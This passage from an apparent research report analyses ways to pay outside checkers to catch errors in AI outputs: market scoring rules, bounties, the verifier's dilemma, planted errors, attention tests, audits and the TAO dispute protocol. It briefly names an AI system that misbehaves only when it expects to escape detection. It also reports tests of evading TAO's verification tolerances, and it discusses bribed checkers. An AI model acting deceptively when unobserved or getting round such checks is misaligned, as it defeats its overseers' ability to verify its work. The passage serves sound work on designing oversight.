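Hanson's design starts from a scoring rule, a formula for paying forecasters according to how accurate their forecasts were. In the logarithmic version, a forecaster who gave probability *r* to the actual outcome receives *b* ln *r* plus a constant. The sponsor chooses *b*, which sets the size of the payments.

A scoring rule works with a single forecaster, but an ordinary market needs someone to take the other side of a trade. Hanson describes a case where only one person has any information about an event, and all the others are aware of their own ignorance. Nobody will trade with that person, so a standard market can't get their information. The pharmacologist is in a very similar position.

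To turn the scoring rule into a market, Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, lets anyone replace the current forecast. The newcomer receives the score for the new forecast and pays the score for the old one. Someone who moves the probability that claim 417 is wrong from *p* to *r* therefore earns:

- *b* ln(*r* / *p*) if the judge rules it wrong
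- *b* ln((1 − *r*) / (1 − *p*)) if the judge rules it right

One of these is always negative, so a trader who moves the forecast the wrong way loses money. A trader who believes the probability is *q* expects to earn *q* times the top amount plus (1 − *q*) times the bottom one. Setting the derivative with respect to *r* to zero gives *q*/*r* = (1 − *q*)/(1 − *r*), so the trader expects to earn the most by entering *r* = *q*, the probability they believe.

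The sponsor's bill depends only on the opening and final probabilities, however many people trade in between. If one trader moves the probability from 2% to 30%, another moves it from 30% to 90%, and the claim is wrong, they receive *b* ln(30/2) and *b* ln(90/30). These add up to *b* ln(90/2), the same as if one person had made the whole move. If the market opens at *p*₀, the sponsor can lose at most *b* ln(1/*p*₀) on a wrong claim and *b* ln(1/(1 − *p*₀)) on a right one.

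Traders can buy ordinary $1 contracts instead of entering forecasts. Let *W* and *R* be the numbers of "wrong" and "right" contracts that the program has sold. It keeps track of a cost function:

*C* = *b* ln(e^(*W*/*b*) + e^(*R*/*b*))

A buyer pays however much the purchase increases *C*. The price of one more "wrong" contract is the slope of *C* with respect to *W*:

*p* = e^(*W*/*b*) / (e^(*W*/*b*) + e^(*R*/*b*))

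Taking logarithms gives *C* = *W* − *b* ln *p*. So someone who buys *k* "wrong" contracts and moves the price from *p* to *r* pays *k* − *b* ln(*r*/*p*). If the claim is wrong, the contracts pay *k*, so the buyer's profit is *b* ln(*r*/*p*), the same as under the scoring rule. To open at 2% instead of 50%, the program starts as if it had already sold *b* ln 49 "right" contracts.

The opening price strongly affects how much the sponsor pays. With *b* at $204, a market that opened at 50% would pay an average of $121 to the first person who traded on the fact that only 2% of the claims are wrong. Hanson advises sponsors to open at their own best estimate to avoid paying for what they already know.

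The logarithmic rule also deals well with errors that occur together. If the research assistant misread one table in a pharmacology textbook, a dozen doses may be wrong for the same reason. Hanson shows that traders can bet on any combination of claims without raising the sponsor's maximum expected cost. For example, they could bet that claim 418 is wrong if claim 417 is, and this wouldn't change the price of claim 417. But computing consistent prices can take impractically long when there are many claims.

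### What a $20 check costs the sponsor

Suppose a perfect checker looks at a claim in a market that opened at 2%. She finds an error 2% of the time and moves the price to nearly 100%, which earns her 3.912*b*. The other 98% of the time she moves it to nearly zero and earns 0.0202*b*. Her average is:

0.02 × 3.912*b* + 0.98 × 0.0202*b* ≈ 0.098*b*

*b* must be about $204 to cover the cost of a $20 check. A bounty pays only for errors, so it must be $20 / 0.02, or $1,000.

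| | Market with *b* = $204 | $1,000 bounty |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor pays if the claim is wrong | $798 | $1,000 |
| Sponsor pays if the claim is right | $4.12 | nothing |
| Average per claim | $20 | $20 |

The subsidy and the bounty would both have to be larger for a less reliable checker. Someone who catches 80% of errors and raises no false alarms would need either a market with *b* of about $278, which has a worst-case loss of $1,086, or a bounty of $1,250. Both would also have to be larger if several people might check the same claim and only one could be paid.

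An advantage of the market is that it pays people for confirming that a claim is right, so a price close to zero could mean that someone has checked it. But the reward is small for the money a checker has to put up. To move the price from 2% to 0.1%, she has to spend $611 on "right" contracts, and she earns $3.92 if the judge agrees. If the judge wrongly rejected even one correct claim in a hundred, she would lose money on average. Confirmations would probably come only from traders with plenty of capital and a lot of trust in the judge.

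At $20 per claim, the sponsor pays as much as it would to have every claim checked, so a subsidy saves money only if outsiders are better than chance at choosing which claims to check. The pharmacologist found one error in five checks. At those odds, *b* could be as low as $25, which pays $98 for an error and about 50 cents for a confirmation. If people like her found all 20 errors with 100 checks, the sponsor would pay only about $2,000. A bounty of $100 per error would cost the same. But at these prices nobody would check claims that looked ordinary, so any errors in them would remain.

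### When the judge rules on one claim in a hundred

So far the judge has ruled on every claim, which defeats the purpose of the scheme. Suppose she rules on a random 1% and everyone else gets their money back. A trader's average profit falls to a hundredth of what it was, so *b* must be a hundred times larger to make the $20 check worthwhile:

| | Judge rules on every claim | Judge rules on 1% of claims |
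|---|---|---|
| *b* | $204 | $20,400 |
| Sponsor's largest loss on a claim | $798 | $79,800 |
| Trader's outlay to move the price from 2% to 0.1% | $611 | $61,100 |
| Equivalent bounty | $1,000 | $100,000 |
| Average subsidy per claim | $20 | $20 |

The average subsidy doesn't change, because the sponsor pays a hundred times as much a hundredth as often, but the payments become much less predictable. If the judge picks 10 of the 1,000 claims, all 10 will be right about 82% of the time, and the sponsor will pay only about $4,100. If one of them is wrong, the sponsor will pay about $83,500.

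A large company could put up with that, but the pharmacologist probably couldn't. Even if she were 90% sure a claim was wrong, moving the price to 90% would take about $46,600 of her own money, and 99 times out of 100 she would get it back with no profit. She could bet less, but then the average reward might not cover the cost of checking the claim. As with Hanson's lottery, the money would have to come from a large fund or a backer.

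The judge could instead review the claims with the highest prices, much as Buterin suggested for posts with a lot of money bet on them. People who found errors would then usually get a ruling, and *b* could return to about $204. Claims that people confirmed would hardly ever get one because their prices would stay low, so the market would work much like a bounty.

### Paying for evidence as well as bets

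A trader can move a price without explaining why, but a judge with little time would benefit from an explanation. Hossain and colleagues address this by changing only one part of Hanson's rule, the liquidity parameter *b*, which measures how much money it takes to move the price. In their design, liquidity falls as good evidence accumulates, and the trader who supplied the evidence collects the difference.

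Suppose a piece of evidence reduces *b* from $204 to $184. A trader who submits it and leaves the forecast alone earns $20 times −ln of the probability the market gave to the actual outcome. If the market gives a 50% chance that the claim is wrong, the trader earns $13.86 whatever the verdict. If the market gives a 2% chance, the trader earns $78 if the claim is wrong and 40 cents if it is right, or $1.96 on average. So the design pays most for evidence, on average, when the traders are most uncertain, and it never charges a trader who submits evidence without betting. Gensyn gives the example of a litigator who has never placed a bet and earns money by submitting a contract clause that one AI model misreads and another reads correctly.

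The sponsor's loss has the same limit as in a Hanson market with the starting value of *b*. But a trader who is certain of the verdict earns nothing extra for evidence, because she expects the full amount from her bet alone. If she were 90% sure, this piece of evidence would add only $6.50 to an expected profit of about $650. Traders therefore have the least incentive to explain clear errors, which a judge could most easily confirm.

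Hossain and colleagues also describe markets that settle without an outside verdict. Once traders have submitted a set number of pieces of evidence, the program picks the winning answer at random, with odds that favour the answer with more support. A setting called the temperature controls how strongly. Suppose the question is which of two AI models is better, and the evidence is 100 test questions, of which one model answers 70 correctly and the other 30. The better model wins the draw 98% of the time at a temperature of 0.1, but only 60% of the time at a temperature of 1.

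The higher temperature protects against traders who withhold evidence that would hurt their bets. At a temperature of 1, someone who holds 10 of the 100 questions can shift the odds by at most 5 percentage points. At 0.1 the limit is 50 points, which gives little protection. Hossain and colleagues reply that the draw only decides who gets paid, and that anyone who wants the answer can read it from the evidence. That seems right for comparing models, where people want the test questions themselves. The argument fits claim 417 less well, because one authoritative source on the dose should outweigh any number of weak ones.

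A language model decides which evidence counts. For questions with an outside verdict, it estimates the probabilities before and after reading each new piece of evidence, and the size of the change determines the credit. In comparisons of AI models, a test question's score is the number of models that fail it divided by the number that pass, so a question that three out of four models fail scores 3. A question that every model passes or every model fails scores nothing. Trading can continue while the language model reads. The program charges each trader the highest price that the pending evidence could justify and later refunds any excess.

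In comparisons, traders can also challenge the model's rulings through the staked disputes described earlier. The highest bidder wins the right to dispute and pays the second-highest bid. Hossain and colleagues want a minimum stake to deter frivolous challengers and a maximum to keep rich ones from dominating. They accept that the model remains a central point of failure because it also decides appeals, though they expect better models to make fewer mistakes.

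A bigger gap here is that the theory assumes evidence is free to gather. It shows that traders should reveal evidence they already have, but not that anyone would spend $20 to find out whether claim 417 is wrong. Hossain and colleagues list the cost of gathering evidence among their open problems. The design also needs an automated market maker, and Kalshi and Polymarket don't run on one.

### Traders that cost almost nothing

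In the essay quoted by Marginal Revolution, Buterin argues that AI traders could produce reasonably good information even in markets with $10 of volume. He mentions the view that small markets can't work without subsidies because they have too few naive traders for skilled traders to profit from. He says that if AI traders also need a subsidy, it will be very affordable.

The arithmetic supports him on cost. If an AI system can check a claim for 20 cents, *b* needs to be only $2.04 and the sponsor's largest loss is $7.98. Covering all 1,000 claims would cost about $200. Most of the benefit would disappear if only 1% of claims were judged, because *b* would go back to $204 and the largest loss to $798. Those sums are still manageable, and an AI trader with a modest fund could spread its bets over many claims more easily than a pharmacologist.

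Even when checking is cheap, a market still needs a sponsor, because without a subsidy AI traders would have nobody to win money from. Grossman and Stiglitz found that when information is cheap enough, everyone buys it, everyone agrees, and trade falls to zero. The last price might be very accurate, but a reader couldn't tell from the lack of trading whether all the traders had checked the claim or none had. This report later uses trading records to examine whether AI systems make money in prediction markets.

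If the sponsor has to pay anyway, it could skip the market and pay informed people directly. A flat fee would pay a lazy checker as much as a careful one, so the sponsor could instead hire one checker and pay her by the scoring rule, at $798 for each error she finds and $4.12 for each confirmation. Hanson's market is the same arrangement when it has only one participant.

A market offers more when the sponsor doesn't know whom to hire, or wants others to be able to correct the first checker. Hanson's 2003 paper notes that combining separate forecasts into one is hard in theory, while traders who see the current price can adjust it themselves. Routine claims may not need a market, since a company could run several different AI checkers on every answer and send disagreements to a judge. But it would still miss errors that only a pharmacologist it doesn't know of would notice, and an open offer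 of money could reach her.

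## Paying only for errors caught: the checking game

Hanson's market maker pays a little to anyone who confirms a correct claim. Bounties and staked disputes pay only for errors, so if they work well enough to get rid of the errors, the checkers' income goes too. Researchers who work on blockchains call this the verifier's dilemma. Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024), in *It Takes Two*, set it out in three steps:

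1. If a scheme deters cheating, no rational producer cheats.
2. If nobody cheats and checking costs something, a checker does best to report "correct" without looking.
3. If nobody looks, cheating is safe again.

Zhao and colleagues prove that no set of rewards and penalties can break this loop if checkers report only pass or fail, an honest output always passes, and checking has a cost. There is then no equilibrium in which the producer is always honest and the checkers always check.

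In *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017) blame the dilemma for a split in Bitcoin's ledger that disrupted the network in July 2015. The computers that add records to a blockchain are supposed to check each other's work for free, but those that skip the check get a head start in the race for the next reward.

### When the producer chooses whether to cheat

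Mamageishvili and Felten (2023), in *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators*, calculate how often people would cheat and how often they would check in an optimistic rollup. This system processes transactions away from a blockchain, then posts the transaction data and the claimed results to it. A rollup is a large-scale staked dispute in which challengers usually have seven days to contest the results.

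In the simplest version, a producer makes a claim and a single checker decides whether to check it. Four amounts matter:

- *C* is the cost of a check.
- *R* is the producer's stake, which goes to the checker if she catches a false claim.
- *L* is what the checker loses if a false claim gets past her.
- *U* is what the producer gains if a false claim gets through.

| | Claim is false | Claim is true |
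|---|---|---|
| Checker checks | Checker gets *R* − *C*, producer loses *R* | Checker loses *C*, producer gets 0 |
| Checker doesn't check | Checker loses *L*, producer gains *U* | Both get 0 |

If she always checked, the producer would never lie and she would be wasting her money, but the producer would always lie if she never checked. So, provided that *C* is less than *R* + *L*, the only equilibrium is for her to check at random and the producer to lie at random, each just often enough that the other gains nothing by acting differently.

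Let π be the chance that a claim is false and α the chance that she checks it. Checking earns her π*R* − *C* on average, and not checking earns her −π*L*. She is indifferent when these are equal:

π = *C* / (*R* + *L*)

A false claim earns the producer (1 − α)*U* − α*R* on average, and a true one earns nothing. The producer is indifferent when:

α = *U* / (*R* + *U*)

The system fails when a claim is false and she doesn't check it, which happens at the rate:

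π(1 − α) = *CR* / ((*R* + *L*)(*R* + *U*))

The odd thing here is that the checking rate falls as the reward rises. A larger stake gives the producer more to lose, so it lies less often, and a checker who expects fewer lies has less reason to look. Suppose the research assistant's producer could make $900 by publishing a false dose, a check costs $20, and the checker forfeits $100 for a false claim that she lets through. These figures are original calculations from the formulas:

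| Producer's stake | Claims that are false | Claims checked | Claims that are false and unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 10% | 90% | 1.00% |
| $300 | 5% | 75% | 1.25% |
| $900 | 2% | 50% | 1.00% |
| $2,700 | 0.7% | 25% | 0.54% |

Raising the stake from $100 to $300 halves the number of lies but increases the number that go undetected. Mamageishvili and Felten show that the failure rate peaks when the stake *R* equals √(*UL*), which is $300 here, and they recommend setting the stake as high as possible once it is past that point. If the checker has nothing to lose (*L* = 0), there is no peak, and a higher stake always lowers the failure rate.

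A larger prize for cheating makes failures rarer, because the checker checks more often. The producer's average gain from successful lies also stays below *CR* / (*R* + *L*) per claim, which is never more than the cost of one check. This limit is reassuring for a rollup, where the producer's gain is money stolen from users, but less so for drug doses, since a wrong dose could harm a patient far more than it benefits the producer.

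Landis (2023), in *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups*, allows the checker to dispute a claim without checking it first. If the checker wins, she gets half of the producer's stake and the system destroys the rest. In Landis's example, both sides post the same stake, a check costs 1/24 of that stake, and a successful attack is worth 24 times the stake. Landis calculates that the producer is honest 67 times in 96 by setting the checker's average profit to zero. But an equilibrium requires the checker to expect the same profit from each option she uses. Under that condition, the producer is honest 11 times in 12, the checker checks 24 times in 25 and never disputes without checking, and one claim in 300 is false but accepted. Landis's conclusion that the producer sometimes cheats still holds.

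These models leave out people who check for other reasons. Mamageishvili and Felten expect real systems to be safer than their formulas imply, because some checkers are altruistic or care about their reputations. Landis adds that heavy users of a rollup may check it to protect their own money. But Teutsch and Reitwießner think a large public system probably has no one who checks loyally without pay.

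### More checkers, more false claims

It seems natural to deal with this by recruiting more checkers. In Mamageishvili and Felten's larger model, *n* checkers decide independently whether to look, and those who catch a false claim split the stake. The producer cares only about whether anybody looks, so the chance of that has to stay at the level that makes the producer indifferent:

1 − (1 − α)^*n* = *U* / (*R* + *U*)

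The chance that at least one checker looks at a claim doesn't depend on the number of checkers. In the paper's main example, a check costs $1, the producer stakes $1 million, each checker stakes $100,000, and a successful lie is worth $1 billion. A single checker would look at 99.9% of claims. With twelve checkers, each would look at about 44%, and the chance that at least one looks would still be 99.9%.

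False claims become more common as checkers are added, though. Each checker expects to share the reward, so checking is worthwhile only if there are more false claims to catch. The rate of false claims rises from 0.9 in a million with one checker to 3.4 in a million with twelve. Mamageishvili and Felten therefore advise having as few checkers as possible, plus some spares in case a few go offline.

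The paper gives a failure rate of 3.445 in a million for twelve checkers, but this appears to be the rate of false claims that the checkers catch. A failure is a false claim that nobody checks. The paper's false-claim rate is 3.448 in a million, and the chance that nobody checks is about one in a thousand, so the failure rate is about 3.4 in a billion. (A table in the same paper gives 5.3 false claims in a million, which fits a penalty near zero for checkers who stay silent while others catch the false claim. The failure rate is then about 5.2 in a billion.) If two of the twelve went offline and the others kept checking at the same rate, the failure rate would roughly triple, from 3.4 to 11 in a billion.

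Mamageishvili and Felten also consider an outsider who posts no stake and can act only after the staked checkers miss a false claim. With one staked checker, the outsider never checks, even if she would collect both the producer's stake and the checker's. False claims are only just common enough to make checking worthwhile for the staked checker, and the outsider would be paid less often. The result can change with two or more staked checkers, but it is discouraging for anyone hoping that a pharmacologist will catch what a professional firm misses.

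### When errors don't respond to checking

All of this assumes that the producer decides whether each claim will be false. Most of the 20 errors in the research assistant's 1,000 claims are probably accidental. A language model that misreads a table in a textbook will misread it whether or not a pharmacologist is likely to check. The error rate stays at 2% however many people check, so checkers still have errors to find.

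The following calculation for this case is original. Suppose anyone can check any claim, nobody can see who else is checking, and every checker recognises an error when she sees one. All those who report an error split the bounty equally. If people choose claims independently and each claim gets *k* checks on average, the chance that at least one person checks a given claim is 1 − exp(−*k*). People keep joining until the average income from a check only just covers its cost:

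*eR*(1 − exp(−*k*)) / *k* = *C*

Here *e* is the error rate and *R* is the bounty. The left-hand side is the average bounty money paid out per claim, divided by the number of checks that share it. With an error rate of 2% and a $20 check:

| Bounty | Average checks per claim | Errors found | Total paid on 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0 | none | $0 |
| $1,100 | 0.19 | 18% | $3,900 |
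| $2,000 | 1.6 | 80% | $31,900 |
| $10,000 | 10 | nearly 100% | $200,000 |

A $1,000 bounty would repay a checker who knew no one else was checking, but any chance of having to share it puts her off. At $10,000, almost every error is caught, but about ten people check each claim, and the sponsor pays for the duplication. Hiring one competent person to check everything once would cost $20,000, which is less than the sponsor would pay in total with a $2,000 bounty to find 80% of the errors. Giving the whole bounty to the first person to report an error wouldn't change the averages, as long as everyone is equally likely to be first. Letting people reserve a claim before checking it would remove most of the duplication, although someone could then reserve claims just to keep others away.

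Coverage is more uneven when checkers can tell which claims look suspicious. If one in five odd-looking doses is wrong, a $1,000 bounty attracts about ten checks to each odd-looking dose and none to the claims that look ordinary.

In this setting a larger bounty always brings more checking, the opposite of what happens with a calculating producer. So it matters a lot which kind of error a scheme is meant to catch. The model with a calculating producer suits a computing provider that could secretly swap in a cheaper AI model, or a producer that takes money to promote a drug. It would also suit an AI system that misbehaves only when it expects to get away with it. The second model suits invented citations, misread tables and arithmetic slips. Actual bounty programmes, covered later, are a better guide to how strongly people respond to larger bounties.

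Many cases fall in between. A producer can't choose which claims its model gets wrong, but over several months it can choose how much to spend on accuracy, and it may spend more if errors cost it money. A version of the dilemma also returns as AI systems improve. If the error rate fell from 2% to 0.1%, the bounty needed to justify a $20 check would rise from $1,000 to $20,000.

### Planted errors

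Teutsch and Reitwießner considered two simple ways to pay checkers and rejected both. A fee for every check gives people no reason to look carefully, and a reward for errors works only if they expect to find some. Their answer was to offer the reward and make sure that errors exist. They credit the suggestion to Buterin and Zamfir, and built it into TrueBit, a system for outsourcing computations from Ethereum. About one task in a thousand contains a forced error:

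1. The producer prepares a right answer and a wrong one, and posts a digital fingerprint of each so that it can't change them later.
2. A random draw tells the producer, and nobody else, which answer to put forward.
3. Checkers decide whether to challenge it before they learn whether the error was forced.
4. Anyone who challenged a forced error wins a jackpot. The producer then reveals the right answer, so the customer still gets it.

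If one task in a thousand has a forced error, the jackpot for a check that costs $20 has to be at least $20,000. Customers fund the jackpots through a tax, which Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate at 500% to 5,000% of the task's cost. They want a generous margin because people dislike irregular pay and to attract several checkers per task. If checkers choose tasks at random and each task gets five on average, the chance that somebody checks a given task is over 99%.

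Large jackpots also attract fraud. With a stake of 10 ether and a jackpot of 1,000, a producer could submit a wrong answer, report it from a second account, and gain 990. TrueBit therefore requires stakes larger than the expected jackpot. To deter checkers from claiming several shares under different names, it also halves the total jackpot with each additional challenge. But a saboteur who finds one forced error can file a hundred challenges, which reduces the jackpot to almost nothing for everyone. Honest checkers may then leave, allowing the saboteur to submit a false answer. To prevent this, TrueBit relies on enough checkers continuing to choose tasks at random despite a single bad payout.

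Mamageishvili and Felten point out that checkers would always check if false claims appeared more often than *C* / (*R* + *L*), but a producer that planted false claims would keep losing its own stake. The designer of the scheme would have to plant them and bear the cost. Landis worries that checkers would then look only at the outputs of whoever plants the false claims.

For the research assistant, the planted errors would have to resemble real ones, or checkers would just become good at spotting plants. The producer would also have to correct them before a reader relied on a false dose. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) avoids the second problem, in the case of AI training, by planting harmless markers. A random seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices, and the producer runs some stages of the training with one of two alternative seeds instead of the usual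 one. The result is still valid, but a checker who repeats the stage with the usual seed gets a mismatch and has to find out which alternative the producer used. She earns a reward for each marker she identifies and loses more than that reward if she guesses wrong.

*SEDULity* (2025) uses similar markers. If the checker and the producer disagree, the producer reveals the marker, which shows whether the producer cheated or the checker skipped the work. Markers get around the theorem in *It Takes Two* because checkers report more than pass or fail. Zhao and colleagues combine markers with peer prediction, a family of methods that pay people according to how their reports compare with other people's, so no trusted judge needs to know the right answer. But the guarantee for each checker assumes that the others are honest, and checkers who all run the same AI model could honestly agree on the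 same mistake.

### Paying for proof of work and fining silence

Since silence in a staked dispute doesn't show that anyone looked, Mamageishvili and Felten suggest making each checker prove that she did. She must post a short message on a small random share of claims, and a formula that combines her private key with the correct answer determines which ones. She can't tell whether it's her turn without working out the answer. If her turn comes with probability *P*, she earns *p* for posting, posting costs her *c*, and she loses her stake *L* if she fails to post, then checking pays when:

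*P* > *C* / (*p* − *c* + *L*)

If a check costs $20, the payment and the stake are $500 each, and posting costs are negligible, *P* must be above 2% to keep a checker honest once she has joined. For joining to be worthwhile, *P* must be above 4%, plus a little more to cover the interest she loses on her stake. The sponsor then pays each checker slightly over $20 a claim on average, which is about what it would cost to hire her, but it knows that she did the work.

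The producer has to hide its answer until the checkers have responded, because otherwise they could copy it. This is simple for a calculation with one correct output. For claim 417, it would mean giving the checker the name of the drug and asking her to find the dose herself. *VeriLLM* (2025) adapts the approach to language models. A checker reruns the model and commits to her results before she learns which parts the system will inspect. She also can't tell tests from live work.

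Lee (2025), in *Looking for Attention*, relies on fines. At random moments the system names one checker, who has a limited time to submit two values that she would know only if she had processed the latest transactions. If there are *N* checkers, a test takes place in a share *t* of rounds, and failing it costs *F*, then staying attentive pays when:

*C* ≤ *tF* / *N*

In Lee's example, each of ten checkers spends about $600 a month, or 14 cents per ten-minute round, and the fine is $498. Testing in 0.28% of rounds is enough, so each checker faces a test about once every 75 days.

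The reward for catching a false claim doesn't appear in this condition, so the tests work even if the producer never cheats. But they only constrain people who have already signed up and posted a deposit, and those people will leave unless a fee covers their costs. The arrangement suits someone who checks claims regularly, but the pharmacologist would have no reason to risk $498 on hundreds of claims outside her field.

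### Random audits

A scheme could also audit a random share of outputs without giving checkers incentives. Landis calculates that this deters a producer only if the share is above *U* / (*U* + *R*), which comes to 96% in the example with a prize of 24 stakes, so almost every output would still need checking. The checker also checks at this rate in equilibrium, because deterring a producer takes the same amount of checking whoever does it.

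Few audits are needed when the producer's stake is large compared with its gain from cheating. If the producer stood to lose 19 times what it could gain, auditing just over 5% of claims would be enough. This works only by deterring cheating, so a 5% audit still finds only about 5% of ordinary mistakes, or one of the research assistant's 20.

### Producers that win their own bounties

A producer can also challenge itself from a second account. It posts a false claim, and if someone notices, the second account files a challenge too and tries to collect the reward. When the whole stake goes to the winning challenger, a producer that succeeds gets all its money back, and the honest challenger has spent $20 for nothing.

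The usual defence is to burn, or destroy, part of the forfeited stake. If half is burned, a producer that wins its own bounty still loses that half. But honest challengers also receive half as much, so the stake must double to give them the same reward.

Lee, Nguyen and Lee (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols*, show that burning isn't enough if only the first valid challenger gets paid. What happens depends on who decides the order:

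- If the producer sells first place, its second account can outbid anyone, because it is paying itself. Honest challengers lose the cost of checking however large the stake is.
- If an outside operator sells first place, challengers bid until the reward no longer covers the checking they have already done.
- If the order is random, the reward must cover everyone's checks. With 50 challengers who spend $20 each, it has to be at least $1,000, plus the winner's cost of pursuing the dispute.

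Lee and colleagues prefer to pay every valid challenger an equal share, so that nobody gains by being first. The shares still have to cover everyone's costs, so 50 checks at $20 each require $1,000. Lee and colleagues also derive a minimum stake that depends only on the number of colluding challengers, but it applies only while colluders stay above a certain fraction of the total. In practice, the stake still has to grow with the total number of challengers. They also assume that fewer than half of the challengers are colluding with the producer, which is hard to guarantee when anyone can open more accounts.

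In *A Protocol for Trustless Verification Under Uncertainty* (2025), a challenger's own stake raises the expected cost of a dispute by the stake times the chance of losing. A $100 stake therefore adds $10 for a pharmacologist who is 90% sure of winning and $40 for one who is 60% sure.

### TAO, a design for checking AI computations

Yao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *TAO*, combine several of these remedies in a system for people who rent computers to run AI models. Such customers usually can't see whether the provider ran the model they paid for or a smaller, cheaper one. Comparing outputs exactly doesn't work, because different chips round numbers in slightly different ways. TAO therefore allows small differences, using tolerances that its designers measured on four types of graphics processor. A dispute goes as follows:

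1. The model's owner publishes digital fingerprints of the model, along with the tolerances.
2. The provider, who is the producer here, runs the model and posts a fingerprint of the result. The result stands unless someone challenges it in time.
3. A challenger reruns the model. If her result differs by more than the tolerance, she opens a dispute.
4. The provider splits the computation into parts, and she points to the first part where their results diverge. They split that part again, and continue until a single operation is left.
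5. A mathematical bound on rounding error settles the question if the discrepancy is large. Otherwise a small committee repeats the operation and votes, using the tighter measured tolerances.

Christiano's two experts used this method to narrow a dispute about trees to a single hill, and it works better here because a computation divides into exact steps. In tests on four models, disputes took 11 to 13 rounds when each round split the computation in two. The challenger used between 0.39 and 1.24 times as much computing as running the model once. Yao and colleagues also tried to change three models' outputs without exceeding the limits. They never succeeded against the measured tolerances, even after loosening them threefold. Against the looser mathematical bound that TAO uses, up to 2.4% of their attacks on one language model, Qwen3-8B, succeeded. Honest runs on 1,000 inputs set off no disputes.

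Random audits and voluntary challenges both catch errors, and customers fund the audits through their fees. Yao and colleagues suggest a combined rate of about 5%. To deter cheating, the penalty must exceed the money saved by cheating divided by the chance of detection. Suppose an honest run costs $1 and a cheaper model costs 20 cents. Cheating saves 80 cents, so at a 5% chance of detection, a penalty of just over $16 is enough. This is affordable because swapping models saves so little, whereas Landis's attacker stood to gain 24 times the stake.

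The voluntary part of the design is weaker. Yao and colleagues take the rate of voluntary challenges as given and show that challenging a guilty provider is profitable. But a challenger has to pay for the rerun before she knows whether the provider is guilty. If the rerun costs $1 and she would receive half of a $16 penalty, checking at random is profitable only when more than one job in eight is fraudulent. A provider deterred by the penalty would cheat far less often than that, so voluntary checking would stop and the audits would have to provide the whole 5%. Yao and colleagues also don't analyse self-challenges. A provider that used a second account to collect the challenger's half would lose only $8, and the penalty would have to double to deter it.

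TAO needs challengers who can rerun the model, so it suits models that anyone can download, or closed ones whose owners give approved checkers access. It verifies only that the provider ran the agreed model correctly. If the research assistant's model has learned the wrong dose for claim 417, every honest rerun will produce the same wrong dose, and a challenge will fail.

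## What a large committed participant can add, and what it endangers

An anchor participant's commitment gives outsiders a reason to look for errors, but it makes the scheme depend on that party's interests, honesty and solvency. These problems differ between sponsors, standing counterparties, standing checkers and backers.

### Sponsors

A sponsor pays the subsidy, which averages about $20 a claim if a check costs $20 and outsiders choose claims at random. It also has to decide who pays the judge, because that affects which challenges outsiders submit.

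In *News Accuracy Bonds*, Hanson proposes that the challenger pay the judging fee up front and get double back if she wins. Suppose the bond is $1,000 and judging costs $100. The challenger gains $1,100 if she wins and loses $100 if she doesn't, so she profits on average from filing whenever her chance of winning is above about 8%.

*Truth Bounties* (Arbel and Gilbert, 2024) proposes similar bonds for anything published online, with private arbitrators as judges. *100% Guaranteed (Not a Guarantee)* (Harper and Bambauer, 2026) quotes Arbel and Gilbert's suggestion that a challenger should pay a single-digit percentage of the bounty. At 5%, blindly reporting all 1,000 of the research assistant's claims would no longer be profitable, since only 2% of the reports would succeed. But filing a hunch with a 6% chance of success would still be profitable on average, and if all challenges were like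 that, the judge would hear about 16 bad ones for every good one.

Sponsors will also want to limit their losses. Hanson suggests a cap, such as two paid bonds for each day's news. If that cap applied to the assistant's list, nobody would have a reason to look for the other 18 errors once two people had collected. He also suggests insurance, which would keep the incentive. One of his commenters doubted that anyone would sell it, because a journalist could deliberately publish a falsehood and have a friend profit at the insurer's expense.

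### Standing counterparties and truth bonds

In *News Error Markets*, Hanson describes "truth bonds", which let authors act as standing counterparties. When someone opens a market on a claim, the author's software automatically offers to sell a large number of error contracts just below a threshold at which the text changes colour. For example, the text turns pink at 5%, so if the author offers contracts at about 5 cents, the text can't turn pink until somebody has bought them all.

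A checker who finds an error gains 95 cents on each contract she buys at that price. With a 2% error rate, the offer repays a $20 check if it includes at least:

20 / (0.02 × 0.95) ≈ 1,053 contracts

These contracts cost her $52.65. If the judge agrees, they pay $1,053, and her profit is $1,000, the same as from the bounty that would cover a $20 check. In effect, the truth bond is a bounty of $1,053 with a 5% entry fee, which the producer keeps if the challenge fails. Someone who bought the contracts on all 1,000 claims without checking any would spend $52,650 and get back $21,060.

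A bigger offer pays the finder more but can leave readers less informed. Suppose the producer offers a million contracts on claim 417 at 5 cents each. A pharmacologist with $1,000 to spend buys 20,000 of them and stands to make $19,000. But 980,000 contracts are still for sale, so the price stays at 5 cents and the text doesn't turn pink. Readers would need to see how many contracts have sold as well as the price. If the producer offered only 1,053 contracts, anyone who wanted to embarrass it could turn a correct claim pink by buying them all for $52.65.

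*Future market for auditing*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, applies a similar idea to software. A developer puts a deposit on the "no bugs" side of a market, and anyone who finds a bug bets on the other side before revealing it to a panel of security experts. Once the bug is public, anyone can bet against the developer and take the money, so the finder needs enough cash to buy most of what is on offer before she tells anyone. Truth bonds handle this well because their contracts are so cheap.

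### Standing checkers

A standing checker avoids the duplicate checks that open bounties pay for, but the sponsor still has to know that she did the check. *Proof of Diligence* (2024), a design for rollups, pays only checkers who can prove that they processed the transactions, which is similar to Mamageishvili and Felten's approach. Each checker also compares the others' proofs with her own results.

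Such proofs deal with laziness but not with bribery. *Accountable Safety for Rollups* (2022) warns that a designated group of checkers becomes a central point of failure, open to bribes and to attacks on its network. A bribed checker does the work, passes every attention test and reports every planted error, and stays silent only about the claim the producer paid her to ignore.

Suppose the judge re-examines 5% of the claims the participant approves, and she forfeits $5,000 if one of them turns out to be wrong. Staying silent about a false claim then costs her $250 on average. A producer that would gain $900 from a false dose could offer her $300 to stay silent, and both would come out ahead. Her stake would have to be above $18,000 to rule this out, because only then would her expected loss exceed the producer's gain.

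A standing checker also makes checking less attractive for everyone else. If she catches 80% of the errors, only four are left in the 1,000 claims, and an outsider who spends $20 on each check would need a $5,000 bounty per error to break even. Yet outsiders are most useful for finding those four, since the standing checker has already missed them. A sponsor that hires a standing checker should probably raise its bounty for the errors she misses, even though it may be tempted to cancel the bounty.

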